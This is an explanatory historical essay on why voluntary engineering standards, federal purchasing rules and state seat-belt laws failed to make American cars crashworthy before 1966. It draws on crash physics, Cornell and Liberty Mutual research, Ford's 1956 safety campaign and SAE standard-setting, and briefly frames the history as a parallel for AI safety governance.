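# Why voluntary standards, government purchasing and state laws failed to make American cars crashworthy before 1966, and which causes recur in AI safety

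## What crashworthiness means and what cars lacked in 1965

Crashworthiness is how well a vehicle protects the people inside it in a crash. It is separate from the ability to avoid a crash, which depends on brakes, tires, lights and the driver. Until September 1966, no federal law set safety standards for new American passenger cars in general. How well a car protected its occupants depended on its maker's choices, practices that industry engineers recommended to one another, state laws about vehicle equipment and, from 1964, the federal government's terms for buying its own cars. In 1965, most new cars still lacked protective features that researchers had been urging for a decade, some of which the makers already sold as extras.

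### The second collision

When a car runs into a wall, the car stops, but the people in it keep moving at its old speed until something stops them. Their impact with the steering wheel, dashboard, windshield or door is called the second collision. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supported, the public health physicians James Goddard and William Haddon may have coined the term in 1962. They argued that the vehicle may do little to start most crashes but is involved in every crash that hurts somebody.

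An object that slows steadily from speed v to rest over a distance d has a deceleration of v²/2d. If a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 meters per second) stops over 0.6 m as its front end crumples, it decelerates at about 150 m/s², or 15 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. An unbelted passenger with about 0.6 m of free space ahead keeps moving at 30 mph and hits the dashboard just as the car comes to rest, about a tenth of a second after the crash begins. If the dashboard and his body together give way by 5 cm, he decelerates at about 180 g, twelve times the car's rate, because he stops in a twelfth of the distance.

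In a real crash, the car does not slow at a steady rate, and an occupant who sits only 0.3 m from the wheel hits it while the car is still moving, at a relative speed of about 21 mph. But how badly the person is hurt still depends on the distance over which they stop and the area of the body that takes the load.

A seat belt ties the occupant to the car before he reaches the dashboard, so that he stops over the car's 0.6 m instead of the dashboard's 5 cm. In the ideal case he feels 15 g, or more if the webbing is slack or stretches. The ordinary belt of the early 1960s was a lap belt, which left the upper body free to swing forward, so a belted passenger could still hit the dashboard. Padding gives him more distance to stop in, and a panel that yields by 10 cm instead of 5 halves the load to about 90 g. The padding has to resist as it yields, because a soft sponge flattens under a light push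 and the head then stops against the metal behind it. Car makers learned this by trial. Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, a 1966 essay, reported that soft padding had done almost nothing to prevent injuries and that engineers had turned to fairly stiff plastic.

A steering column that collapses under load cushions the driver's chest, much as padding cushions the passenger's head. It also removes the danger that a crash will push a rigid shaft back toward the driver. *What’s Good for General Motors Was…* (The Rumpus, 2009) describes photographs, public by 1961, of a crash test at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which dummies were impaled on the column.

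Door latches keep people inside the space where all these devices work. Someone thrown out through a door hits the road or a tree, with no engineered stopping distance. A strong passenger compartment keeps that space from collapsing, but the front end has to be weak enough to crush. If it were so stiff that it crushed by only 0.3 m, the car's deceleration would double to about 30 g, and a belted occupant would undergo all of it.

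### What researchers had shown by 1961

Hugh DeHaven, an inventor who had survived a mid-air collision as a trainee pilot in the First World War, spent years asking why some people lived through impacts that should have killed them. In 1942 he published a study of eight people who had fallen from great heights. One of them, a 27-year-old woman, jumped from a seventh-floor window and broke head first through a pine-board roof at 40 mph. She survived with a cut scalp and a fractured vertebra. According to Scroll.in, DeHaven was intrigued that the roof was more badly damaged than she was. He concluded that the body can briefly bear about 200 g when the force acts across its long axis, and that changes in structure could therefore reduce injury in aircraft and cars "within wide limits".

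That figure does not show that the 180 g dashboard was safe, because a knob or a metal edge puts the whole load on a few square centimeters of forehead. DeHaven's remedy was to distribute the pressure as well as to reduce the impact. Nader's *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety* quotes his rule of thumb that a head can be injured by hitting something solid at 15 mph, but fares better at 50 mph than in a fall on ice if the surface it hits dents by five or six inches. By the formula above, that 50 mph impact comes to between 170 and 200 g, about the same as 30 mph into 5 cm, because the stopping distance needed to keep deceleration constant grows with the square of the speed.

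In 1952 DeHaven spoke at the annual meeting of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), the professional body whose committees wrote recommended practices for car parts. He said Americans rode in cars like fragile goods that a careless shipper had left loose inside the container.

John Stapp, an Air Force medical researcher, supplied the evidence from living subjects, including himself. On December 10, 1954, he rode a rocket sled to 632 mph and stopped abruptly. *The Human Crash Test Dummy* (Reichhardt, 2010) gives the peak deceleration as 46.2 g, while the Air Force Flight Test Center's *December 10, 1954* gives 40 g. By either figure, a restrained man had survived two and a half to three times the deceleration of the car in the 30 mph example. Stapp's work led to a yearly conference on car crashes, starting in 1955 (New Mexico Museum of Space History, *John P. Stapp*), so his findings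 spread beyond the Air Force.

Neither man had built a car, but Frank Crandell, chief engineer of the insurer Liberty Mutual, set out to build one whose occupants would survive a crash at 40 to 50 mph. His project ran from 1951 to 1961 and produced two prototypes. Liberty Mutual and Cornell University made Survival Car I in 1957 from a 1956 Ford Fairlane, with more than 60 protective features. The Henry Ford's *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car* (2016) describes doors that folded like an accordion and latched in three places, head restraints, seat belts, a padded dashboard and a pair of control handles in place of the steering wheel and column. The driver sat in the middle. The research behind the car, which drew on Cornell's studies of real crashes, had found that people thrown from a car were more than twice as likely to suffer serious injury. The prototype is weak evidence that anyone could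 sell such a car, because it did not run, according to The Henry Ford's catalog entry.

Survival Car II, of 1961, is much better evidence. The team refitted a 1960 Chevrolet Bel Air at minimal cost, adding features such as seats with high, rounded backs to prevent whiplash. The Rumpus, quoting an earlier article, reports that Crandell drove one for 240,000 km around the country to exhibitions. That mileage shows that an ordinary production car could carry the equipment and still work as a car, but not that it would have protected people in a 50 mph crash, which remained a design aim. John Gordon, the president of General Motors, called a safe vehicle of this kind "completely unrealistic".

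### The death toll

Counts of road deaths in these years differ by source. The figures here come from the official series, the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). Its counts are lower than those used at the time by newspapers and the National Safety Council, a private safety organization. For 1965 it lists 47,089 deaths, while Time printed 49,000. Different definitions probably account for part of the gap. According to a note to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-17*, statisticians adjusted federal data from before 1975 to fit the modern definition of a fatal crash.

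The official count of traffic deaths rose from 36,285 in 1961 to 45,645 in 1964. More driving explains only part of that increase, because deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles also rose. That rate had fallen for decades, from 14.00 in 1937 to 4.92 in 1961. It then rose to 5.08 in 1962 and 5.39 in 1964, fell to 5.30 in 1965 and reached 5.50 in 1966. If the rate had stayed at its 1961 level, about 4,000 fewer people would have died in 1964.

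These totals include pedestrians, whom a more crashworthy car would not have helped, but most of the dead were occupants. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for the federal safety agency, counts 28,183 deaths among people in cars and light trucks in 1960, and estimates that all the safety technology then on the road saved 115 lives that year. The estimate is rough because Kahane had to extend a statistical model back before 1975, when the detailed federal crash census began, but even ten times as many lives saved would be few compared with the deaths. How many more lives a better car could have saved was a matter of judgment. According to Time, safety engineers at Harvard, Cornell, some insurers and the government believed in 1966 that a stylish, economical car could cut highway casualties by half, though they were counting better brakes and tires as well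 as crash protection.

### Who could act

Car makers could change their designs voluntarily. Governments could force them to, but the states held authority over roads and traffic. In the first decade of the century, the makers' own association and the American Automobile Association lobbied for national regulation, but Congress saw no need to supersede the states, Albaum writes. In late 1955 the American Medical Association's delegates urged the President to ask Congress for a national body to approve and regulate car construction. Congress passed no general law on vehicle safety until the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of September 1966. Until then, according to Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021), the federal government was unwilling to tell private companies what to do. Federal agencies had no authority over the cars that private buyers drove, but they did buy cars themselves.

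Before 1966, crash protection could reach the public in three ways. Carmakers could adopt it voluntarily, alone or through SAE's recommended practices. States could require equipment by law, individually or together. And a federal law of August 1964 required safety devices on cars the government bought. Its sponsor, Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama, had pursued it since the 1950s. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, issued a list of 17 required devices in June 1965, for cars of the 1967 model year.

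There are five competing explanations for why voluntary standards, government purchasing and state laws failed to make cars crashworthy, and more than one may be true. Authority was split among the states, so no single government could set terms for a product sold nationally. The industry dominated the writing of standards. Crash records were too poor to show which parts of a car killed people. Officials and safety organizations saw drivers as both the cause of the problem and the way to fix it. Finally, nobody had the power to test new cars and keep bad ones off the market. If poor data was the main problem, protection should have spread soon after good evidence appeared, whereas evidence alone should have changed little if the main problem was missing enforcement. Which causes mattered most is also relevant to AI safety, because developers of advanced AI systems in the United States now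 work under a comparable mix of voluntary commitments, state laws and government purchasing terms.

### A yardstick for failure, and the cars of 1965

Failure here means the gap between the protection that somebody had shown to be feasible and the protection that carmakers fitted as standard. The death toll is a worse measure because it also depends on mileage, speed and drinking. A patent alone does not show that a device is feasible. An inventor patented a car airbag in 1953, but in 1966 a researcher who was testing the idea told Congress that engineers still had to develop ways to inflate and deflate it fast enough, so its absence from cars in 1965 does not count as a failure. Standard means fitted unless the buyer objects. Goddard and Haddon had argued that safety measures should not wait for public demand, because measures that need people's continued cooperation work less well.

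Heitmann's *Automobile Safety* describes the typical American car before the 1950s as having hard protrusions on the dashboard, no seat belts, a steering column that would not collapse and doors that opened on impact. Some of that had changed by 1965, but announcements for the next two model years show what was still missing or optional. When General Motors named six safety features that would become standard on its 1966 cars, Time's *Autos* described them as "now optional on most models". Lewis (1965) gave a date for when fleet buyers could get rear belts. *The General Motors Energy-Absorbing Steering Column* (Skeels, 1966) presented the column as new equipment for 1967.

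| Feature | Status on 1965 models | What the sources report |
|---|---|---|
| Front lap belts | Standard | Major makers announced them as standard from January 1964 (Albaum) |
| Safety door latches | Standard | Makers began to install them after 1954 (Albaum) |
| Deep-dish steering wheel | Standard at Ford | Ford introduced it on all its 1956 models (Time) |
| Rear lap belts | Optional on most cars | Standard at Chrysler from April 1965, at Ford and American Motors on 1966 models (Lewis) |
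| Padded dashboard and sun visors | Optional on most General Motors models | Standard on the company's 1966 cars (Time) |
| Collapsible steering column | Absent | Standard on almost all 1967 models (Time) |
| Shoulder harness | Not standard | Makers were still working on a design in 1966 (Time) |
| Front head restraints | Not standard | GSA planned in 1966 to demand them on its 1968 cars (Time) |
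| Rigid cabin with crushable front and rear | Absent | Critics were still asking for it in 1966 (Time) |

The missing features do not all count equally against the manufacturers. The case that a rigid cabin was feasible rested more on critics' arguments than on crash tests of an actual car. The steering column is harder to judge. Ford's specialists began work on a safer one in 1953 but had not mastered it in time for the 1956 models, so those cars got a deep-dish wheel instead. The thirteen years between that first exploration and a General Motors production part may mean that the problem was hard or that few people were working on it.

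There is no such doubt about rear belts and padding, which carmakers had already designed, tooled up for and priced. Time reported that at least five features that became standard across the industry for 1966, including rear belts, padded instrument panels and outside mirrors, had together cost between $50 and $75 as options the year before. Lewis noted in March 1965 that buyers would be able to have even the standard belts, front and rear, deleted from the order.

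## Car makers' own choices and the standards their engineers wrote

Car makers fitted some crash protection before the Second World War, though no law required it. Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who treated people injured by car interiors, won the attention of Walter Chrysler, and the 1937 Dodge had handles and knobs designed to do less harm in a crash. Studebaker did something similar in 1939. The war interrupted this work and, Albaum writes, the established makers then forgot about it. They also ignored a conference appointed by President Roosevelt, which had asked them in 1936 to improve their cars voluntarily rather than wait for the government to require it.

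Crash protection could come voluntarily from one company that hoped to sell it, or from engineers at several companies who agreed on a common practice. Ford made the only large attempt to sell it, in 1956, and the industry cited the result for years as proof that buyers did not care about safety.

### The Nash belt of 1949

Nash Motors put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949, checked a year later and found that people had used only 1,000 of them, or 2.5 percent. George Romney, who later ran Nash's successor, American Motors, told Congress that customers had wanted dealers to take the belts out. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the federal safety agency, describes how car makers used the episode to argue that trying to sell belts was hopeless.

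Nash's seat belt was a poor test of demand for crash protection. Nash had made it for a reclining seat, to hold a passenger who was lying back. Nobody had yet run a serious campaign to explain belts to the public, and many people believed they were safer if a crash threw them clear of the car. Researchers at Cornell University did not publish their evidence disproving that belief until 1954.

Still, the Nash figure is evidence that owners who had belts in their cars did not use them, which is a different problem from refusing to buy them.

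### Why Ford tried to sell safety

Alex Haynes, Ford's executive safety engineer, had worked in aviation for eight years before he joined the company. In 1951 he and Fletcher Platt, Ford's manager of traffic safety, started a research project on what forces reach the body in a crash and how a better interior could reduce them. Ronan argues that this was a large concession for a car maker, because it meant accepting that crashes would happen and that the maker could reduce the injuries.

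In 1955 Ford compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 that did not. It matched the groups by make, weight, year, seating position, type of accident, speed of impact and how often the doors opened. Counting injuries of any degree, it found an improvement of about 60 percent with belts. The sample was small, and people who bought belts in 1955 were probably unusual. But matching the crashes by speed and type addresses the objection that belt buyers were cautious drivers who had gentler crashes.

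Haynes won over Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division. McNamara had to persuade older executives, some of them from General Motors, who thought any mention of accidents hurt sales. He used Cornell's findings and argued that the government would soon step in if the industry did not act. He also had a commercial motive. Chevrolet had restyled its cars for 1956 while Ford had hardly changed its own, so he needed something else to advertise.

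Ford called the resulting package Lifeguard Design.

| Feature | How it worked | Status on the 1956 Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Door latches | Steel plates engaged the lock so that a crash was less likely to spring the door | Standard |
| Deep-dish steering wheel | The hub sat six inches below the rim, and the wheel collapsed slowly under the driver | Standard |
| Rearview mirror | A plastic backing held broken glass in place | Standard |
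| Padding on instrument panel and sun visors | It cushioned the head | Optional, $16 |
| Front lap belts | They were anchored to the car's structure | Optional, $9 |

Ford sold the padding and belts at cost. The company's brochure listed the belts at $9, according to The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design* (1956). That price is consistent with the $25 that Ronan gives for belts and padding together. Dealers charged another $12 to install a pair of belts.

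The company considered the cost of making seat belts standard and left them optional. Each belt cost it about $5, so putting five in each of 1.5 million cars would have cost $37.5 million, for a device that most buyers did not yet understand.

### The campaign and its end

Ford opened the campaign in September 1955 with a safety forum in Detroit, where Benson Ford invited the other makers to join in, Time reported. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to $21.8 million and set aside a third of that for safety. This works out to between $4 and $5 for each car it sold, nearly the cost of one seat belt. A crane lifted a Ford by its seat belt on live television. Dealers received brochures comparing pictures of crashed Fords and crashed Chevrolets. Within a month, almost 60 percent of car owners in a national survey knew what the package was for and connected it with Ford.

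Chevrolet advertised power and styling with the line "the hot one's even hotter". It took an early lead, and Ford stayed close until late December, when General Motors began to widen the gap. In late January 1956 Ford's top management told its public relations department to play down safety. Ford ran new advertisements in March, and by late summer its advertising did not mention safety. The 1957 Fords kept the five features and added no new ones.

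Ford's executives gave falling sales as the reason. According to Curbside Classic, a site for car enthusiasts, Henry Ford II remarked that McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars, though the site gives no source. In Nader's account, by contrast, a General Motors executive telephoned Ford's vice president of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign, with the approval of General Motors' president, Harlow Curtice. He wrote that General Motors also appealed to its former men at Ford, including the chairman, Ernest Breech, and complained that Ford was making people think about collisions when they should be enjoying cars.

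The call and the surge in General Motors' sales both came in December, so the dates don't show which account is right. Ronan's only source for the call is Nader. Pressure of this kind would fit General Motors' open hostility to seat belts that year, but Chevrolet's lead alone gave a worried management enough reason to change its advertising.

### Did safety fail to sell?

The industry's lesson from 1956, "safety doesn't sell", combined several claims. One was that talk of crashes drove buyers away, which the sales record contradicts. Ford's share of new car registrations rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while General Motors stayed at 50.8 percent. This was Ford's best share since 1928, except for 1954, when Chrysler's sales collapsed and Ford picked up many of its customers. Ronan adds that Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5 percent, against 26.6 percent for the industry,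 but his production totals imply an industry decline of only about 15 percent, so the registration shares are more reliable evidence. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* also finds that Ford neither gained nor lost ground to Chevrolet.

Some Ford officials believed that the safety campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than they would otherwise have expected in a bad year. In questionnaire results that McNamara released in 1957, 14 percent of the buyers of 1956 Fords named safety as their most important reason for choosing the car. That is about 206,000 of the division's 1.47 million customers, so the officials' estimate may have come from the questionnaire. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have bought a Ford anyway.

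There is better evidence on whether people would pay for the devices. To rebut the slogan, Nader drew on a Ford press release, which claimed that no option in the company's history had caught on so fast in its first year. Buyers ordered padding on 45 percent of 1956 Fords, whereas automatic transmission had reached 25 percent in its first year, tinted glass 6 percent and power steering 4 percent. The comparison overstates demand for safety, since Ford sold the padding at cost for $16 and an automatic transmission cost many times as much. But it does show that buyers did not reject protection regardless of price.

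Seat belts sold less well. Ford claimed that one buyer in seven took them, while a figure based on sales is 11.2 percent. (Curbside Classic gives 20 percent, which is hard to reconcile with either.) Shortages limited sales. McNamara testified that buckle makers used to supplying about 50 a month suddenly had orders for 1,000 a day, and that Ford could not keep its dealers stocked. So at least 11 percent of buyers wanted belts at that price.

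The other makers are a rough control group, because by late 1955 they all offered belts and none promoted them as Ford did. Ronan estimates that 5 to 7 percent of all buyers of 1956 cars bought belts, which implies about 3 to 6 percent among buyers of makes other than Ford. Promotion and a low price seem to have at least doubled demand.

I would judge the people behind the slogan more harshly if more buyers had chosen belts. Ford advertised belts heavily and sold them at cost, yet nearly nine out of ten new Fords still left the factory without them, and the sales figures do not show how many owners wore the belts they bought. Every customer got the latches, steering wheel and mirror because Ford made them standard equipment.

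Ronan's estimate that Ford's retreat led to 200,000 deaths over ten years is much too high. It is based on Ford's forecast that belts would save 20,000 people a year, applied in full from the first year, as if every car had belts and every occupant wore them. To match that forecast in 1960, lap belts would have had to save 71 percent of the people whom Kahane counts as dying in cars and light trucks. John Moore, who directed the Cornell project, had refused to estimate how many lives belts would save.

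### Latches took a year and belts took nine

Door latches are the strongest example in favor of voluntary action. In 1949 Sergeant Elmer Paul of the Indiana State Police began asking officers to record in detail how people in fatal crashes had been hurt. The records showed a pattern of people being thrown out of the car or striking its interior. Cornell researchers extended the work to non-fatal injuries. In December 1954 they published their finding on the danger of being thrown out and recommended better latches and seat belts.

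General Motors was putting safety latches on every car it made by June 1955, and Ford and Chrysler had them on their 1956 models that autumn. The three largest makers had acted within a year of the report, without a law or federal standard. Cornell's later studies of thousands of accidents involving 1956 Fords found that door openings had fallen by up to 60 percent. But Nader (1959), in *The Safe Car You Can't Buy*, still put doors that flew open on impact first on his list of lethal designs.

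General Motors did this almost in secret. According to Time, it had not announced the latches when reporters asked about its safety plans in September 1955. Around the same time, its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, told a reporter that he did not know what to believe about doors opening in crashes, and suggested that perhaps people opened them to get out.

Evidence also supported seat belts. Cornell published a study of 1,039 survivors of light plane crashes in 1953, and the American Medical Association asked car makers in June 1954 to consider belts for all cars. Chrysler and Ford offered them as options in 1955, and American Motors and General Motors followed later that year. But belt anchorages did not become universal until the 1963 models, and the major makers announced front belts as standard only from January 1964, nine years after Cornell's recommendation.

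The difference lies mostly in what each device required of the buyer. A latch worked without the buyer thinking about it, and a maker could fit it without mentioning accidents. A belt reminded the owner of accidents. It also cost extra, took a mechanic two or three hours to install, could stain clothes and had to be fastened on every trip.

### How engineers wrote a belt standard

An SAE recommended practice usually began when a maker, a supplier or an outside body wanted a common specification. SAE assigned the subject to a committee of engineers, many of whom worked for car makers and their suppliers. The committee drafted the practice, worked through objections until there was broad agreement, and sent it up for approval and publication. Companies could use the practice or ignore it. The Commerce Department wrote in a letter printed in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's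 *Automobile Seat Belt Standards* (1962) that industry, national standards groups and federal agencies had developed most automotive standards cooperatively, and that these standards lacked the force of federal law.

Insurers asked for a seat belt standard because new firms were entering the business and buyers could not judge a belt's strength by looking at it. The Association of Casualty and Surety Companies took the problem to the American Standards Association, a private body in which different industries agreed on national standards. It called a meeting on November 30, 1954, with belt manufacturers and representatives of the insurance, safety and car industries. Three more meetings followed, and most members agreed that a standard was needed.

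SAE and the Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA), the car makers' trade body, opposed the project. The AMA argued that a standard would be premature and would duplicate SAE's work, though it conceded that SAE would not finish until the late 1950s. The Highway Traffic Standards Board of the American Standards Association voted, found no consensus and dropped the project. The consensus requirement had let the car industry stop a standard that most of the participants wanted, and the work stayed with SAE.

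This is the clearest evidence for industry dominance in the episode, but SAE published its belt recommendations in November 1955, only a year after that first meeting and well ahead of the AMA's forecast. If the AMA was trying to delay them, it gained little time. Ronan does not record who sat on the SAE committee or how its members voted, so his account doesn't show whether car makers weakened the text.

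The committee started from the Civil Aeronautics Administration's 1950 standard for aircraft belts and added results from university crash studies, car makers and belt makers. The aircraft standard covered the strength and durability of the materials, the width of the webbing, slippage at the adjuster and how the buckle worked. A closed belt had to hold 3,000 pounds. If all of that force restrains a 170-pound person, the person decelerates at nearly 18 g. That is more than the 15 g of the ideal 30 mph crash described earlier, but less than the 20 g that the American College of Surgeons had requested in February 1955. Ford, Chrysler and American Motors used the aircraft standard for the belts they sold before SAE finished its own standard.

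Other companies were less careful. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, which tests products for its subscribers, bought 39 brands of seat belt and tested them with methods devised by the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Two-thirds of the brands failed, with buckles breaking, stitching tearing and webbing slipping. The rejected brands included belts offered as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards. These were not SAE's tests, so a belt that failed may still have met SAE's recommendations, but publishing those recommendations had plainly not kept bad belts off the market.

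A seat belt standard became compulsory only when Congress passed a narrow law that covered belts but not the rest of the car. The Commerce Department published the required standard in December 1964. The National Bureau of Standards had done the technical work in cooperation with SAE, and the text was essentially the same as SAE's current standard. By then, SAE's engineers had written a standard that federal officials were willing to enforce, but this was hardly an independent check because SAE had helped with the federal work.

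### The trade association and common timing

The AMA dealt with whether car makers should offer belts at all, which SAE's belt specification left open. In 1955 it set up a committee to study belts because the industry might need an official position. Gandelot of General Motors chaired the committee. Ford did not belong to the AMA at the time, but its engineers took part at his invitation.

Engineers from six companies signed the resulting report. They pointed to their long driving experience, more than 40 years in some cases, and concluded that seat belts were not essential for safe driving. They wrote that until it was known whether belts protected or injured people in major collisions, it would be unethical to recommend them and not legally justifiable even to offer them as options.

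The medical evidence for that caution was poor. Gandelot cited a study at Ohio State University in which researchers strapped sedated dogs into a cage and dropped it. The dogs suffered internal injuries, but the belts were the kind window washers wear, and they ran across the dogs' stomachs. A Cornell researcher who had worked with records of people in aircraft crashes said belt injuries were so rare as to be practically nonexistent.

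Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the findings, and the AMA never published them. Within months General Motors was selling belts, after declaring that it would not. The company had more than half the market and chaired the committee, but it could not get the other large makers to follow its view. Competition had improved protection, though only for buyers who asked for it.

After 1956 no maker repeated Ford's experiment, and important changes tended to arrive across the industry at once. American makers had acted together before, when they adopted the sealed-beam headlight for the 1940 models. It combined the bulb, reflector and lens in one unit and gave drivers better lighting. A company that moves with its rivals need not fear that it alone will bear the cost or frighten its customers. A physician writing in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1955 thought that no maker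 could carry out a complete safety program by itself, and Senator Paul Douglas suggested in 1956 that the industry might act together under an exemption from antitrust law.

The drawback of a common date is that it has to suit the company least willing to act. In 1956 that company was General Motors, which was also the largest.

### What the industry could say for itself

The makers had been doing more safety work than their critics acknowledged. Ford had run crash-injury research since 1951, General Motors had a safety engineer whom DeHaven contacted in early 1952, and Chrysler drew on its own laboratory and proving-ground tests when it decided to offer seat belts. Ford was interested enough in Cornell's work to offer a large grant. Moore turned it down because money from a single company might make the results look biased, and Haynes then helped him approach the other makers. Chrysler agreed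 at once. General Motors refused, even after two appeals to its most senior men.

From 1955 to 1957, Ford and Chrysler gave Cornell's project $600,000, half its budget. Albaum says General Motors joined in 1957, while Ronan says it joined in 1958 and only through the AMA. These grants paid for much of the evidence that critics later used against the industry. They were also small. Chrysler spent $175 million restyling its 1956 cars, more than 500 times its likely share of the three years of grants. The comparison leaves out what the makers spent in their own laboratories, for which there is no comparable figure.

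They also had a statistical argument. *Design Factors in Automotive Safety* (1956), a paper published by SAE, used 25 years of figures to show that accident and fatality rates had fallen while traffic grew enormously. The official series confirms the decline. The paper also reported that vehicle failures accounted for only 14 percent of accidents on the Pennsylvania Turnpike over 13 years. But that percentage only measures what caused the accidents. If a careless driver runs off the road in a car with perfect brakes and the steering column kills him, the accident is not counted as a vehicle failure.

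The industry's most reasonable doubt was whether people would wear belts. Some motorists feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, although Cornell found fire in only 0.2 percent of injury-producing accidents and submersion in 0.3 percent. Others disliked the bother or worried about their clothes, and Consumers Union found that every brand it tested stained fabric to some degree. The makers' doubt later proved correct. Albaum writes that engineers developed airbags because so few people were using the belts in their cars. A company therefore had good reason to be unsure about belts in 1955, but that reason did not apply to padding or steering columns, which protect people even if they never think about safety.

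### Lower standards, late standards or missing questions

Before 1966, voluntary action gave every buyer of a new car better latches and, eventually, front belts, and gave every Ford buyer a better steering wheel. Cornell's researchers found that the 1956 Ford's wheel had cut chest injuries in half. In *A Short History of Automotive Safety Program Management, 1900-1970*, Lundstrom (1970) concludes that voluntary cooperation on highway safety generally also had considerable success but never quite reached its goal. He blames a shortage of money and knowledge, and the division of the work among states and cities.

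The seat belt case shows little sign that the industry's control of standards made them weaker. The aircraft specification was a reasonable place to start, and the federal government later adopted SAE's text nearly whole. A better explanation for the failures Consumers Union found is that SAE's standard was a recommended practice, which nobody had to follow.

The evidence that car makers delayed is stronger, though they delayed installing safety equipment more than writing standards for it. A seat belt specification existed in 1955, but the major makers did not fit front belts as standard until eight years later. In 1956, 45 percent of Ford's customers ordered padding, yet it was still optional on most General Motors cars in 1965. The makers delayed belts partly because they sincerely doubted that people would use them. I think they delayed padding because it was not a priority for them,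 since the product existed, the price was low and buyers had shown that they wanted it.

The car makers' control over which questions came up probably mattered most. SAE's belt recommendations covered how a belt should perform, but left it to each company's management whether to install belts and whether to limit how hard a driver's chest could hit the steering wheel. General Motors held that safety meant preventing accidents, which it saw as a job for driver education, law enforcement and road design. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) describes the same claim as a long-standing position of the car companies. Anyone who accepted it had no reason to ask for a standard on how well the whole car protected its occupants in a crash. Liberty Mutual had raised that issue with its Survival Cars, but the makers ignored or mocked them, and insurers then stayed out of car design for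 a decade.

Outsiders with some power of their own could change the timetable. At the House hearing on belt standards in August 1962, Representative Paul Schenck credited "voluntary action of the industry" for the anchorages that would appear in all 1963 models. The Commerce Department told the committee that three states had already passed laws requiring belts in new cars.

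## State equipment laws and the interstate compact

Those three states were using the strongest power any American government then had over the design of private cars. A state could forbid dealers to sell cars that lacked a given device, or refuse to register those cars. Neither rule bound manufacturers directly, but a manufacturer that ignored either one would lose its sales in that state.

The Wisconsin Legislature (1961) made it illegal to sell, lease or trade a car at retail to a state resident, from the 1962 models onward, unless it had belts for the left and right front seats. North Carolina used registration instead of a sales ban. The North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Require Seat Belt Anchorages on Certain Motor Vehicles* (1961) required anchorages for at least two front belts on new vehicles registered in the state and made or sold after July 1, 1962.

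### Borrowed standards

A state that required a device also had to define it. Wisconsin told its motor vehicle department to write specifications for belts, but also to accept any belt, anchor and installation that met SAE's specifications. The department therefore had little reason to develop its own tests. *Fleets Go for Seat Belts*, an article apparently from 1963 in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, reported that about 20 states regulated the quality of belts on sale and that most of them followed SAE's standards and test procedures.

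Borrowing SAE's standards gave the states competent text they didn't have to write, but it left them with SAE's gaps. Until SAE revised its belt standard around that time, neither it nor any state had a specification for shoulder harnesses, which were already popular in Europe. In California, the lack of a standard had kept harnesses off the road.

SAE's belt tests also did not include the car, so a belt that passed could still pull out of a weak floor. Ronan records SAE's advice that checking the floor's reinforcement generally required a test in the vehicle itself. For recent models, SAE suggested getting the data from the manufacturer. A state without a laboratory had to rely on figures from the company it was regulating.

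States also copied from the Uniform Vehicle Code, a set of model laws from a 1926 national conference under Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce. According to Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, the code began as three model acts, on registration and titles, on licensing drivers and on operating vehicles on the road. None of them was mainly about how to build a car. The National Safety Council later pointed to a report from the Hoover conferences with 26 recommendations on safe design and three on regulating it, but these had little lasting effect. In 1959 the Bureau of Public Roads, the federal highway agency, said the conferences' other recommendations had not lasted as well as the code, largely because nobody had organized continuing professional work on them.

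States could rely for equipment approvals on a compliance program at the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members ran the state vehicle departments. Former AAMVA staff later continued the program elsewhere. VESC's website describes the successor program as a way for manufacturers to prove that their equipment meets existing standards. Such a program saves fifty departments from checking the same product, but it cannot help where no standard exists.

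AAMVA was not pressing for new ones either. It opposed the Roberts bill, which covered only cars the federal government bought, saying the bill would probably cause "serious injury to the economy of this Nation" and make automotive engineers stagnate.

### The belt laws of 1961 to 1964

The states' greatest success began with laws requiring anchorages, strengthened points in a car's floor where an owner could attach seat belts. Anchorages cost little and removed most of the work of fitting a belt later. According to EBSCO, a 1961 New York law required them on all cars sold in the state. North Carolina passed its own law the same year.

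Contemporary sources disagree about when anchorages became universal. Schenck dated them to the 1963 models, and Automotive Fleet's *Hotline News* (1963) dates them to the 1962 models. Time's *Travel Buckling Down*, published just after Wisconsin acted in 1961, reported that Detroit's carmakers were already fitting them to all their cars. The earlier date is probably right, because Time was describing cars then in production. If so, the carmakers acted before North Carolina's deadline but in the same year that at least two states passed laws, so Schenck was generous to call the anchorages voluntary.

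Laws requiring the belts themselves spread quickly after Wisconsin's.

| Date | States with belt laws | What car makers were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 1961 | Wisconsin, from the 1962 models | Fitting anchorages, with belts as an option |
| August 1962 | Three, with Mississippi and Virginia starting on 1963 models | American Motors put belts in 13 percent of its cars that year, up from 3 percent in 1961 |
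| February 1963 | Five | Ford had reportedly proposed to the AMA that all makers fit belts from 1964 |
| Later in 1963 | Fifteen and the District of Columbia | Chevrolet, Ford and American Motors fitted belts to about 20 percent of cars at the factory |
| January 1964 | Laws due to be in force in at least 13 states | Major makers made front belts standard |

Laws in ten states were due to begin with the 1964 model year or calendar year: Georgia, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, New Mexico, North Carolina, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Washington. Michigan and New York were to follow in 1965, and about a dozen other legislatures were considering bills.

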